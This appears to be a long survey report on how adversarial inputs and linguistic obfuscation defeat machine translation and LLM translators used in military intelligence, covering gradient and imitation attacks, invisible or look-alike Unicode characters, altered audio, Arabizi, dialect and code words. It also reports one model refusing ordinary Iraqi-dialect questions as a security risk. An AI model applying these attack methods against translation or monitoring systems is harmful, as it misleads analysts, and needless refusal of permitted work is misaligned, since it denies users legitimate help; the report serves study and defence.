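Call the translation system f, the original message x and the altered message x′. The attacker allows himself a budget of b changes and looks for the x′ that maximises

D(f(x′), f(x)), subject to dist(x, x′) ≤ b

Here D measures how far the new translation is from the old one, and dist counts the changes to the message. The altered message must also mean the same to a human reader, because otherwise a different translation would be correct. For example, changing one letter of the German "Nacht" (night) gives "nackt" (naked), and a system that translates this as "naked" has made no mistake. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore ruled out any change that produced another word in the system's vocabulary.

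An attacker can control a single word in a translation by crafting the input to change the probability that the model assigns to that word. The loss for a word t is J = −log P(t), which is small when the model assigns t a high probability at that point in the sentence. The attacker minimises J to force t into the translation, or maximises J to remove it, for example to delete the word "not".

This search is harder for text than for images. A pixel can become slightly brighter without anyone noticing, so an attacker can calculate how to change each pixel and adjust thousands of them slightly at once. Letters have no intermediate values, so the attacker has to replace whole letters, and a reader may notice each replacement. The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of letters replaced. A message of 60 letters in a 30-letter alphabet allows 1,740 different replacements of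 one letter, about 1.5 million of two, and more than 100 trillion of five.

### Random misspellings

The crudest attack skips the search and damages words at random. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) damaged transcribed talks in French, German and Czech this way before translating them into English. The table gives BLEU scores for two of their German systems: Nematus, a leading translation toolkit at the time, and a network that builds each word from its letters.

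| Change to the German text | Nematus | Letter-based network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.22 | 34.79 |
| Real people's spelling errors, in about 40% of words | 10.68 | 14.02 |
| Two neighbouring letters swapped in each longer word | 3.39 | 9.25 |
| One letter in each word replaced by a neighbouring key | 0.61 | 6.40 |
| All the letters of each word scrambled | 0.29 | 1.02 |

People cope with misspelled text much better than translation systems do. A German speaker had no trouble translating a sentence with scrambled letters inside its words, whereas the translation system Nematus copied most of it unchanged into its English output. Google Translate's score for German fell from 38.7 to 18.6 when the text contained errors that real people had made, and running a spell-checker first raised the score only to 25.0. For Czech, the spell-checker made the translation slightly worse.

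These results show general degradation, since the experimenters damaged a large share of the words and could not control which errors followed. The systems had also been trained only on clean text. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports that adding artificial misspellings to the training data recovered 20 to 50 per cent of the BLEU lost to natural errors. A system for intercepts would need such training anyway, because speech recognisers produce faulty transcripts even when no enemy interferes.

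### Calculating which letters to change

An attacker who has the model's internal weights can calculate which letters matter. Ebrahimi and colleagues used the gradient, a list of numbers that estimates how much the loss would change if each part of the input changed slightly. Their system represented each letter as a row of zeros with a single 1 in that letter's place. Replacing a with b moves the 1 from one place to another, so the estimated change in loss is

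ΔJ ≈ ∂J/∂x(b) − ∂J/∂x(a)

Running the model once forwards and once backwards gives this estimate for every possible replacement at every position. The attacker makes the most promising change, recalculates and repeats. Insertions, deletions and swaps work similarly. The estimates are rough (their correlation with the true change in loss is 0.61) but good enough to rank the candidates.

This precision hardly matters to an attacker who only wants to spoil the translation. When the team inserted a letter into every German word, random insertions reduced the BLEU score to 4.31 and calculated ones to 3.91. Precision matters much more when the attacker wants to remove one chosen word. Using the gradient, the team needed to change an average of 1.9 characters in French and German and 1.5 in Czech, compared with 5.3 to 7.7 when the changes were random. These averages cover every attack that removed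 the word, even if it also garbled the rest of the sentence.

Replacing one word with another chosen by the attacker was harder still. It worked best when the model already ranked the new word second for that position, and the success rate was less than a tenth as high when the word ranked hundredth. One successful attack turned "therapist" into "psychopath" by changing a few letters of the German word. Another turned "competition" into "throwaway", but only by scrambling the German beyond recognition. If this pattern holds for other systems, the day or place name in a message may be easier to change than its general meaning, because "Tuesday" is often among the most likely alternatives to "Thursday".

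The US Army Research Office funded this work, but the system was a small civilian one, trained on at most 235,000 sentence pairs. It was not very accurate. Even without an attack, it translated "1901" as "1931" and "Frankfurt" as "France". A stronger model would probably have fewer near-misses for an attacker to exploit.

An attacker can also change whole words. In *A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2019) trained a program by trial and error to alter sentences so that their meaning stayed the same but the translation got worse. The program worked against both an older type of network and the Transformer. Such changes are harder to notice than misspellings, although readers often find paraphrased sentences odd.

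### Practising on a copy

Operators of commercial translation services keep their models' weights secret, so an attacker can't calculate gradients directly. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) got round this by building copies. They sent about 4.5 million English sentences to the services run by Google, Bing and Systran, and trained their own models on the German translations they got back. The copies came within 0.6 BLEU of the originals on a standard news test. A copy of Google's Nepali-to-English system scored 22.0 against the original's 22.1, so copying also worked for a language with little data. The team estimated that the data for an English-to-German copy could cost as little as $10.

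They then used gradients to find inputs that made the copies fail, and tried those inputs on the real services. In the main test, they took 200 English sentences and tried to turn one word of each German translation into its opposite. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

| Service | Attack worked on the copy | Successful attacks that also worked on the service | Share of all sentences |
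|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 87.5% | 22% | 19% |
| Bing | 79.5% | 12% | 10% |
| Systran | 77.0% | 23% | 18% |

The attacks usually replaced 10 to 13 per cent of a sentence's tokens, or two or three in a sentence of 20. In one case, changing "100°F" to "102°F" made Google's German translation read "22°C". Wallace and colleagues describe only one safeguard for the sentence's meaning, a rule against inserting the target word or its synonyms. Some altered sentences may therefore have differed in meaning from the originals, in which case the figures overstate the number of real mistranslations.

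The team also found a short string of odd words that didn't have to be tailored to the message. In 76 of 100 test inputs, it made Bing omit both the string and everything after it. A sender could in principle write a harmless opening, add the string and put the real message after it. But anyone who opened the original would see the strange words, and even an analyst who couldn't read the language would notice that the translation was too short.

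The team also produced gibberish that the services translated as threats. Someone could send such text in bulk to waste analysts' time, and no recipient would need to understand it. Gibberish that worked on the copies also worked on the services 11 to 17.5 per cent of the time.

All these attacks worked in April 2020, and the team reported them to the three companies, so the inputs themselves may have stopped working long ago. The method matters more to armed forces, because it shows how an attacker could prepare attacks on a system without having its weights. But making the copy took millions of outputs from the target, and an enemy can't get outputs from a closed military network. The team also tested a model trained on public data without querying Google. Attacks built on that model worked on Google's system 8.8 per cent of the time, about half as often as attacks built on the copy. Someone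 attacking a military version of a commercial LLM would be somewhere between an attacker who can query the target and one who can't.

### Letters that look the same to a reader

Computers store each character as a number, under a standard called Unicode that covers nearly all writing systems. Some characters with different numbers look identical, and others are invisible. An attacker can therefore change a message's stored form without changing how it looks, and so has little trouble keeping the meaning intact for a human reader.

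In a harmless example from *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) used Google Translate to translate "paypal" into Russian, then replaced the Latin letter "a" with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same.

| | Ordinary word | Altered word |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | paypal | paypal |
| Number stored for the letter "a" | 97 | 1072 |
| Units the model receives | A familiar name, whole or in a few pieces | Fragments from two alphabets, or a marker for an unknown word |
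| Russian output in 2021 | PayPal | папа ("father") |

The change takes effect before translation begins, when the tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, compares the stored numbers with a fixed vocabulary. The altered word matches no familiar entry, so the tokenizer breaks it up or marks it as unknown, and the model has to translate from unfamiliar pieces. Google doesn't publish how its system divides words, so the third row describes the general mechanism rather than the exact pieces. The output suggests that the model treated the Cyrillic letters as part of a Russian word.

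Boucher and colleagues tested four kinds of hidden change: look-alike letters, invisible characters, control characters that reverse the display order, and characters followed by a backspace that deletes them on screen. A search program started with 32 random placements of these changes in a sentence, then combined and altered the most damaging ones for up to ten rounds. It needed only the system's output, not its weights. The team attacked an English-to-French model from Facebook with 500 sentences, making up to five changes in each. Each sentence took about seven minutes. Across all the tasks tested, a single change could significantly reduce performance, and three were enough to make most of the models practically useless.

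The team also attacked Google Translate and Microsoft's service, using only 20 sentences because of the cost. Inputs crafted for one service also harmed the other's translations, so an attacker may be able to develop inputs on one system and use them against another. But 20 sentences are too few to show how often this would work.

Reordering lets an attacker cause the most precise errors. In one of the team's examples, a reader sees an instruction to send money to account 1234. The computer has stored the digits as 4321, with a hidden command to display them backwards. The system correctly translates the stored text, so the French version gives the account as 4321. Poisoning seldom falsified numbers, but reordering could falsify a time or a map reference in the translation while the intended recipient reads the correct one in the original. The change is easy to detect, however, because even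 an analyst who doesn't know the language can compare the digits in the original with those in the translation.

The stages around translation can be attacked too. Hidden changes caused a name-labelling model to give at least one word a label chosen by the attacker in up to 90.2 per cent of attempts. Invisible characters had no effect on that model, probably because its tokenizer ignores them. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), which describes an attack on automated fact-checking, reports that the search for damaging changes often selected names and main verbs, which are also the words an intelligence analyst most needs.

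Hidden changes to text can also keep a message out of search results. In *Boosting Big Brother*, Boucher, Pajola and colleagues used such changes to manipulate the results of Google, Bing and an open-source search engine. A Google search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results in 2021, but none when they added 250 invisible characters to the query. Altered documents are also hard to find, because the index stores the altered words. An analyst whose keyword search misses a message has no reason to suspect that it exists.

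Criminals already use these tricks. In 2018, phishers put invisible characters into malicious links to get past Microsoft's email protection, according to *Fall of Giants* (2021), which lists 24 such characters. Software can easily remove most invisible characters, but look-alike letters are harder to remove. The danger therefore depends on whether the system's builders thought to include this filtering.

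### How far LLM translators resist

These translation experiments used NMT systems from 2021 or earlier. LLMs are trained on far more text, including a lot of badly spelled text from the internet, and they handle damaged input better, though not perfectly.

In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open LLMs in 12 languages, including Arabic, Hebrew and Russian. They added realistic typing mistakes, such as hitting a neighbouring key on that language's keyboard, to 10, 40 and 70 per cent of the words. Performance fell on every type of task as errors increased. Further training to follow instructions improved results on clean text but could make a model more sensitive to errors.

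Translation from English withstood the errors better than translation into English, which is the direction English-speaking intelligence agencies mostly need. But the models were civilian and small, with 13 billion weights at most, and the errors were random. Zhao and colleagues also left numbers untouched, so the experiment doesn't show how well LLMs preserve times and quantities in damaged text. An attacker who calculated which errors to introduce would presumably do more harm, but how much more is unknown.

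Invisible characters still affect some LLMs badly. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, inserted one after every visible character in a set of school mathematics problems. This splits the word "the" into six tokens, half of them noise. The accuracy of Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized Chinese model, fell from 95.6 to 57.5 per cent, but that of the larger DeepSeek-Reasoner fell only from 94.4 to 88.5 per cent. With three invisible characters after each visible one, Qwen3-30B solved almost none of the problems, while DeepSeek-Reasoner solved 70.6 per cent.

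Longer inputs made the damage worse. With an irrelevant introduction before each problem, Qwen3-30B's accuracy hardly changed on clean text but fell to 22.3 per cent on text containing the invisible characters. Many intelligence documents are much longer than a mathematics problem. Telling the model to remove the noise before solving the original, shorter problems raised its accuracy from 57.5 to 72.8 per cent. The effect on translation may differ, because a translation can be slightly wrong in many places, whereas a mathematics problem has one right answer.

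Results from European languages may not carry over to the languages of the material that armed forces collect. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) points out that researchers designed most of these attacks for alphabetic languages and have done little to test them on Japanese, which mixes several writing systems. In Arabic, an attacker can also add diacritics, the small marks above and below letters, a method reviewed in *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (2026). Writers of ordinary Arabic omit most of these marks, so a reader would probably find the added ones fussy rather than wrong.

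### Altered recordings

Sound is easier to alter than text because it is nearly continuous. A typical speech system receives 16,000 numbers for each second of audio, so an attacker can slightly change each of the 240,000 numbers in a fifteen-second intercept. The attacker can therefore use the methods developed for images. Someone attacking a speech recogniser wants it to produce a false transcript.

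Some newer systems translate speech directly. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes altered recordings that pushed Seamless, Meta's speech translation model, towards a meaning the attacker chose. The attack worked for any output language. Seamless converts speech into a representation of its meaning that all its languages share, so one altered recording can produce the false message in several languages. Optimising the recording for more languages at once also made it work better in languages the researchers had not used to craft it. If a military system had the same design, allies who translated an intercept separately into English and French could get the same error and take it for confirmation.

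Whether such recordings would still work after a radio transmission is an open question. Military radio narrows the range of frequencies and adds static, and digital sets often compress a voice so heavily that the receiver has to reconstruct it. Any of these could destroy small, carefully calculated changes. An attacker could try to design changes that survive a simulated radio link, but the real distortion varies with distance, weather and equipment. The attacker also has to tailor the changes to the recording, which is possible for a message prepared in advance but much harder for a live conversation.

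### Altered images and scanned pages

An altered image could in principle mislead character recognition software, but the available evidence is less direct. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports an attack on a model that describes photographs in several languages. Small changes to a photograph, calculated to worsen its description in one language, also worsened it in the others. The test used captions, not pages of text, and the attack aimed to make the descriptions worse rather than to produce a specific error.

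*Invisible Threats* (2023) describes an attack on character recognition itself, but the attacker must first poison the software. When a page carries a particular visual patch, the poisoned software reads the visible letters correctly but also adds invisible characters, which an unpoisoned system would not do. A person checking the transcript sees nothing wrong, but the invisible characters can disrupt the translation that follows.

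Sound character recognition protects against most hidden changes because it reads only what is visible. Boucher and colleagues converted their altered sentences into images and read them back with recognition software, which defeated every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most of those that used look-alike letters. Printing a message and scanning it back into text has the same effect, even when it isn't meant as a defence.

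### What survives the journey to the analyst

An altered message must reach the enemy's software with its alterations intact. The table combines test results with inferences from how each change works.

| Change | Likely to survive | Likely to disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | Copying, text messages, printing and scanning | When a person or a spell-checker corrects it |
| Look-alike letters | Copying, text messages | When someone retypes the text; usually when someone prints and scans it |
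| Invisible characters | Copying, text messages | When someone retypes the text, or prints and scans it |
| Reversed display order | Transfer as a file | When someone retypes the text, or prints and scans it |
| Characters deleted on screen | Direct transfer of the stored text | In most programs, when someone copies and pastes it |
| Altered audio | Exact digital copying | Uncertain for noise, compression and radio |

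The entries on text messages are based on *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), which tested altered messages by sending them through ordinary SMS and its successor, RCS. Look-alike and invisible characters arrived intact and looked the same on Android phones and iPhones.

None of the changes to text affects a voice intercept, because the software creates the text from the sound after the interception. A speaker can't, for example, pronounce a Cyrillic "a" differently from a Latin one. These attacks therefore threaten emails, chat messages, social media posts and captured files, but not battlefield voice traffic.

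### Would a sender damage his own message?

In *Hiring a Hackable Colleague*, a master's dissertation on AI in intelligence work, Lievisse Adriaanse (2024) argues that researchers have concentrated on autonomous weapons, although armed forces use AI more for intelligence. The experiments on translation reflect this imbalance. They show that an altered sentence can mislead a civilian system, but the researchers rarely consider who would send it or to whom.

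The attacker controls the input because an intelligence agency collects his messages and feeds them to its software. But his own side needs to understand the messages, which limits the methods he can use.

Heavy misspelling largely fails that test. Readers can cope with scrambled letters in ordinary prose, but soldiers under fire have to get names, times and coordinates exactly right. Hidden changes, such as look-alike letters, do better. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) reports that look-alike letters affect people only slightly or not at all, even when the match is imperfect. But the recipient must read the message by eye. If he searches his messages for a place name, pastes coordinates into a map or uses translation software himself, the hidden changes can cause him the same trouble they cause the enemy.

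A sender who can run every message through a program that adds invisible characters could encrypt it instead, which would protect it from human readers as well as machines. Hidden characters therefore make little sense for private messages between organised forces, except perhaps where encryption itself would attract attention.

Hidden characters make more sense when the sender wants many people to read the message, because the sender can't encrypt it without knowing in advance who the readers will be. Boucher and colleagues imagine a government that incites violence against a minority on social media in a language that the platform's moderators can't read. Hidden characters would leave the posts legible to supporters while disrupting machine translation and abuse filters. Calls to join a militia or gather at a certain place could escape an intelligence agency's monitoring in the same way.

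A decoy message, written only to mislead the enemy, removes the conflict. Nobody on the sender's side needs to understand it, so the sender can damage the text however he likes. He might leave altered files on a laptop he expects the enemy to capture. But if he wants the enemy to believe something false, he can write it in plain language, which any translation system would handle correctly. Altering the text helps only when he wants the original to look harmless to a linguist and the translation to look alarming, or the reverse.

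The sender's gain also depends on how the agency handles bad translations. A garbled translation may lack the keywords that would raise its priority, in which case nobody opens it. But if the agency sends garbled text to a linguist, the attack draws the attention of the person best able to read the message. Invisible characters can also draw attention, since a short program can find them and unusual ones have few innocent explanations. A force that used them only in important messages would help the enemy identify those messages.

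## Can people hide meaning from the machine by how they speak or write?

In multilingual obfuscation, a sender chooses languages and words that the enemy's software handles badly, without tampering with the characters of the message. The sender can use a rare language, a dialect, a mixture of two languages, an unexpected script, slang or agreed code words. None of these methods requires access to the model, and all except the change of script also work in speech, where hidden characters are useless.

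All the methods exploit the fact that models have few or no training examples of some kinds of speech and writing. A model can learn what a word means, or which language it belongs to, only from examples. The table shows which stage of the process each method is likely to disrupt first. This is partly inference, because most tests measure one stage at a time.

| Method | Stage likely to fail first | What the training data lacks |
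|---|---|---|
| Rare language | Language identification, then every later stage | Everyday text and transcribed speech |
| Dialect | Speech recognition | Written examples, since most formal writing uses the standard language |
| Switching language mid-sentence | Language identification and search | Sentences with a language label for each word |
| One language in another's script | Language identification | That language in that script |
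| Slang | Translation and keyword sorting | Recent or local uses of a word |
| Agreed code word | Keyword sorting | The secret meaning, which appears nowhere in public |

A wrong language label is especially harmful, because it sends the message to the wrong translator and every later stage works from the result.

Most people who write in these ways are not hiding anything, so an intelligence agency that treated such writing as suspicious would flag far too many innocent people. *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects* (Keleg, Ben Abdallah and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 189 Arabic speakers about Arabizi, which is Arabic in Latin letters and digits. Those who favoured it mostly cited convenience, such as being able to type faster or mix in French without changing keyboards. *Script Gap* (2025) describes an Indian maternal health service where 56 per cent of patients' messages used Latin letters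 instead of the language's own script.

### Labelling the language

Language identification looks almost solved on clean text. GlotLID, a free tool that covers more than a thousand languages, has an average F1 score of 96.5 on professionally translated sentences. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a tool misses text in a language or labels other text as that language.

Scores are much lower on ordinary web pages. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested eight tools on 373,230 lines of web text labelled by speakers of 109 languages. GlotLID averaged 68.6 on the languages it covers. An older tool, CLD2, averaged 79.3, but it covers only 68 of the 109. These figures are probably too high, because the team used existing tools to find the pages, so the test is missing text that no tool recognised.

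One cause is that most of the training text for many small languages is religious, often a translation of the Bible. A tool trained on scripture then has to recognise the same language in an argument about football or a request for fuel.

LLMs do not solve the problem. On a sample from several test sets, GPT-5 scored 91.8 for 76 widely supported languages, slightly below GlotLID's 93.5. For African languages it scored 66.6, compared with 90.6 for GlotLID, which needs a tiny fraction of the computing power. But GlotLID had an advantage here because some of the test text came from Bibles, like much of its training data.

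Language-identification tools also confuse related languages, often in favour of the larger one. *CHALIS* (Tichý and Libovický, 2026) collected sentences that are correct in both Czech and Slovak. GlotLID labelled 83 per cent of them Czech and OpenLID 91 per cent, although a third tool labelled them Slovak more often. GlotLID also labelled 97 per cent of sentences that are correct in both Portuguese and Galician as Portuguese. This does little harm to the sentences themselves, since a Czech translator can handle a sentence that is also correct Czech. It matters more when the rest of the message contains words that exist only in the smaller language.

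The Foreign Policy Research Institute goes further, claiming that some rare languages, such as Uzbek, wholly lack military terminology and that AI is therefore useless for them. Uzbek probably does have military terms, since Uzbekistan has an army. Ordinary Uzbek isn't scarce online either, and Ortiz Suarez and colleagues had more lines of it than of any other language. But military Uzbek could well be rare in training data, which would be enough to cause errors in the words an analyst needs.

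### One language in another's letters

Writing a language in a different script defeats most language identification tools. When Tichý and Libovický converted Russian, Bulgarian and other languages from Cyrillic into Latin letters, three of the four tools they tested scored zero on every language, after near-perfect scores on the original text. The fourth, GCLD3, scored 76 for Russian and 68 for Bulgarian, probably because it has separate labels for those two languages in Latin letters. All four scored zero on Kazakh in Arabic script, although Kazakh has long been written that way.

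The same change affects translation models much less. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) reports that small LLMs translated Russian written in Latin letters into English almost as well as Russian in Cyrillic. So a message in romanised Russian may be easy to translate but never reach the right translator.

Arabizi is harder than romanised Russian because it has no standard spelling. Keleg and colleagues cite an earlier study that found 69 spellings of "God willing" in Algerian comments. Words that are spelled differently in Arabic script can also look the same in Arabizi. "Matar" can mean either "airport" or "rain", so an analyst who searches for it will get weather reports, and one who searches for "airport" in Arabic script will miss the Arabizi spelling.

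For *How Well Do LLMs Understand Tunisian Arabic?*, Mahdi (2025) collected 100 social media comments in Tunisian Arabizi and asked seven LLMs to convert each comment into Arabic script, translate it into English, and classify it as positive, negative or neutral. The table shows four of the models. METEOR is a translation score from 0 to 1 that gives credit for synonyms.

| Model | Character error rate in Arabic script | Translation (METEOR) | Correct classification |
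|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.15 | 0.45 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 58% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.26 | 0.37 | 60% |
| Qwen 3 | 3.16 | 0.09 | 44% |

Qwen 3's error rate means its output needed about three corrections for every character in the correct text. Gemini was the best translator but one of the worst at classification, where answering "positive" every time would have scored 37 per cent. A model that translates a message well may therefore still classify it wrongly. But 100 comments are too few to rank the models reliably, and Mahdi wrote all the reference answers himself.

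His results also cast some doubt on the Russian experiment, which used BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. On the Tunisian comments, the worst translators scored 0.85 on this measure and the best scored 0.91. Romanised Russian could therefore score nearly as well as Cyrillic even if the model got important names or dates wrong.

*Script Gap* found that LLMs were also worse at sorting the health messages when the text was in Latin letters, by 8.6 per cent on average. The models often listed the right symptoms in their written reasoning but then put the message in the wrong category. If a military system had the same fault when ranking intercepts, an analyst who checked its translations would find nothing wrong, even though urgent messages were at the bottom of the list.

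Researchers disagree on how much of this damage is permanent. *5-Dialects-BN* (2026) tried converting romanised Bangla dialects back into their own script before giving them to LLMs. This recovered almost none of the lost performance, and the paper concludes that romanisation destroys information. However, the conversion got 14 to 21 per cent of the characters wrong, which could explain the poor result equally well.

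The experiments in *One Script Instead of Hundreds?* (2026) suggest that the weakness comes from training data instead. Models trained on romanised text from the start performed on average only 0.5 to 1.3 per cent worse than models trained on the original scripts. A developer could therefore remove much of the weakness by adding romanised text to the training data. These models had an easier task, though, because software had romanised their text consistently, whereas Arabizi writers each spell in their own way.

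### Dialect

Arabic speakers share a standard language for newspapers and official documents, but they talk and text in dialects that differ from it and from one another. Training data is mostly in the standard language.

Current LLMs translate written dialect into English fairly well. *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* (Jon, Bondok and Bojar, 2026) tested models on standard Arabic and 15 national dialects. Most models produced good English without being told which dialect they were translating. Translation from English into dialect was much worse, and many models scored below 10 BLEU, a level that usually means the output is unusable. Naming the target dialect in the prompt raised GPT-4.1 mini's score from 6.0 to 23.6 for Egyptian, but only from 2.6 to 7.6 for Tunisian.

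BLEU exaggerates these failures, because it penalises any spelling that differs from the reference and dialects have no standard spelling. In a manual check of 100 sentences, GPT-4.1 mini's Egyptian translations scored 96 out of 100 for accuracy. EuroLLM, a European model, scored 93 for accuracy but only 36 for dialect, which suggests it conveyed the meaning mostly in standard Arabic.

Dialect therefore protects a writer less from an English-speaking agency than its reputation suggests. However, Jon and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned from the test sentences during training, so their scores on fresh intercepts could be lower. Troops who want to address dialect speakers in their own dialect face the larger problem.

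*Mizan* (Alseelawi and Aljumaily, 2026) reports a much larger gap between standard Arabic and Iraqi material, but the gap doesn't measure dialect alone, because the Iraqi average includes a task that the standard one lacks. Most of the 27 models tested scored 14 to 18 points lower on the Iraqi material. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 100 on the standard questions and 84.4 on the Iraqi ones. The extra task was to extract details, such as the date and the issuing authority, from an imitation official letter, and Astra scored 53.7 on it. To average 84.4, it must have scored close to 100 on the other two Iraqi tasks, which were multiple-choice questions about the dialect and about Iraq.

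The gap is therefore poor evidence of whether the best models understand Iraqi Arabic, but it does show a weakness that matters for captured documents. When asked for the issuing authority, the models often copied the full hierarchy from the letterhead instead of naming only the issuing office, and they sometimes invented details.

Smaller models have more trouble with dialect. *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025) tested 19 open models with up to 13 billion weights on five Arabic dialects and found persistent gaps in performance. In *Mizan*, the smaller models sometimes confused Iraqi words with similar standard Arabic ones, such as the Iraqi word for "many" with the standard word for "hobby". Armed forces that need translation without a network are likely to use models of about this size.

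All these tests began with written text. In a voice intercept, a speech recogniser has to transcribe the dialect first, and it may have been trained mostly on news broadcasts and other formal speech. If an unfamiliar English accent lowers a recogniser's accuracy by several percentage points, a dialect with different words and grammar will probably lower it more. The strong translation results cannot be applied to battlefield radio until the recogniser has been tested on dialect speech.

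### Switching languages mid-sentence

Many bilingual people switch languages within a sentence, which linguists call code-switching. Software that gives each message a single language label can't represent this, and tools that label each word have been unreliable. In *MixLID*, Hong, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested three existing tools on eleven language pairs and found that they labelled on average 34, 55 and 72 per cent of words correctly. The team's own model reached 93 per cent.

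Part of that advantage may arise because the new model's training text and the test came from the same collection of mixed text. On a different collection, its lead over the best older tool fell from 22 points to 9. Nearly all the language pairs combined English with a European or East Asian language, and none included Arabic, so the results are weak evidence for how well the tools would handle the mixture of Arabic and French common in North Africa.

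LLMs lose some, but not most, of their accuracy on text that mixes languages. In *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026) mixed other languages, including Hindi, Japanese and Toba Batak (a regional language of Indonesia), into difficult factual questions in English. Performance fell by about 11 per cent on average. GPT-4.1's score fell from 40.1 to 36.8, while the open model GPT-OSS 120B fell further, from 28.3 to 22.2. LLMs generated the mixed questions, and real speakers may switch languages less predictably.

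*Lost in the Mix* (2025) also found modest losses when it replaced nouns in English test questions with foreign ones. Arabic nouns lowered the score of the Arabic-focused model ALLaM by about 6 points. But improvements in models may not carry over fully to mixed text. *MuBench* (2025) found that larger models gained more on single-language text than on mixed text, so the gap grew with model size.

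Mixing languages harms search more than question answering. *Code-Switching Information Retrieval* (2026) tested the kind of search model that RAG uses to match documents to a query. When Japanese was mixed with English, one English-centred model's score for ranking search results fell from 60.17 to 25.75. Training on many languages reduces the problem. When Spanish was mixed with English, the same model lost about 10 points overall, while a multilingual one lost about 5. An analyst's search tool might therefore fail to find a mixed-language message that their LLM could translate well.

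### Safety filters and screening tools

Commercial LLMs have safety filters meant to recognise and refuse dangerous requests. A tool that screens foreign text for threats does a similar job, since it also has to judge from the wording whether a text is dangerous. If a model's safety filter is weaker in a particular language, a screening tool built on that model may be weaker in that language too.

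Keleg and colleagues cite 2024 research that attributed some safety failures in LLMs to developers' neglect of Arabizi. It is less clear whether the newest models' filters are still weaker in low-resource languages. Alseelawi and Aljumaily wrote 50 questions to test safety in an Iraqi context, but had not published the scores because human judges were still marking the answers.

Alseelawi and Aljumaily did find the opposite error. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model with stricter safeguards than others in its family, refused seven questions about everyday Iraqi words, including those for "now", "good" and "children". It classified the questions as a cybersecurity risk in three separate runs. The other 26 models did not refuse any questions. They suggest that the developers had calibrated the filter on text with too little Iraqi dialect, so ordinary words looked abnormal.

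A screening tool with this fault could flood analysts with false alarms. It could also return an empty result for a message, whether harmless or important, and later software might treat that message as containing nothing of interest. A missed threat is harder to discover than a refusal, as long as the system records refusals and sends them to a person.

### Agreed code words

Code words work differently, because they can hide the meaning even when every stage works correctly. Suppose the two men in the intercept had agreed to call the landing "the wedding" and the fuel "the flowers". The software would correctly translate their message, which would say that the wedding is on Thursday night and that Salim should bring the flowers. The sorting stage would then give it a low score, as it does for thousands of messages about real weddings.

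The best-known military example combined a code with a rare language. From 1942, the US Marine Corps used Navajo speakers to send radio messages in the Pacific. The speakers used an agreed vocabulary in which the Navajo for "turtle" meant a tank and "iron fish" a submarine, and they spelled out other words with a Navajo word for each letter. The Japanese forced Joe Kieyoomia, a captured Navajo soldier who had no training in the code, to listen to the messages. He recognised the words but could not make sense of them.

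Much like Kieyoomia, a modern translation model for Navajo would have understood the words but not what they stood for in the code. Better training data weakens the protection that came from using a language few listeners knew, but not the protection added by the code.

Much of the radio vocabulary used in Ukraine is closer to trade jargon than to a secret code. Soldiers on both sides call the dead "two-hundreds" and the wounded "three-hundreds", terms that go back to the Soviet war in Afghanistan. Russian troops have also used "pencils" for soldiers and "cucumbers" for shells. A conventional translation system may render these terms literally, turning a request for more soldiers into a request for more pencils. But journalists and bloggers have explained such terms many times, so an LLM trained on that material has a good chance of interpreting them correctly.

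No training data can contain a private code that two units agreed on this morning, and none of the benchmarks described here tests this case. In a long conversation, an LLM might still infer from context that "cucumbers" are something a mortar crew fires. A single short message provides much less context, and a wrong guess that sounds plausible could mislead an analyst more than a literal translation would.

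### How long the protection lasts

The sender and receiver must both know the language or code that hides the message. A force can use a rare language only if it has speakers in every unit that needs one. To use code words, it has to distribute a list that the enemy may capture. Informal codes also cause mistakes on the sender's own side, especially when units that have never worked together join the same radio network.

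A rare language narrows down who is talking because it has few speakers, and an agency can have a linguist read every message its software fails to label. Arabizi can also reveal which country a writer comes from. Keleg and colleagues found that Arabic speakers could generally recognise the spelling habits of people from their own country, even in sentences without distinctive local words. Common habits such as Arabizi and code-switching attract less attention than a rare language, but millions of people write this way, so commercial developers have good reason to make their models handle it.

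LLMs have removed some of the obstacles earlier tools faced. Older systems usually had to convert Arabizi into Arabic script before translating it, and errors in the conversion led to errors in the translation. *Arabic natural language processing* (2019), a survey of the field, cites a system for translating Algerian Arabizi into standard Arabic that scored 4.26 BLEU without conversion and 6.01 with automatic conversion. Even when people converted the text by hand, the system scored only 10.74. LLMs can translate Arabizi directly into English, and their broader training gives them more context for slang and misspelled words.

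The scores alone do not prove the improvement. Gemini's translations of Tunisian Arabizi scored about 11 BLEU in Mahdi's test, hardly more than the old system scored with human help, although the dialects and target languages differ too much for a fair comparison. The near-perfect answers to questions about Iraqi words and the good English translations of many dialects are stronger evidence, but both come from written Arabic and from models that may have been trained on the test material.

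An agency can also keep recordings and process them again when a better model arrives. A sender who uses an obscure dialect to protect an informant's name therefore needs models to remain unable to translate it for years. If he only needs to hide a landing planned for later that week, a few days of confusion are enough.

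## Can a text give orders to the AI that translates or reads it?

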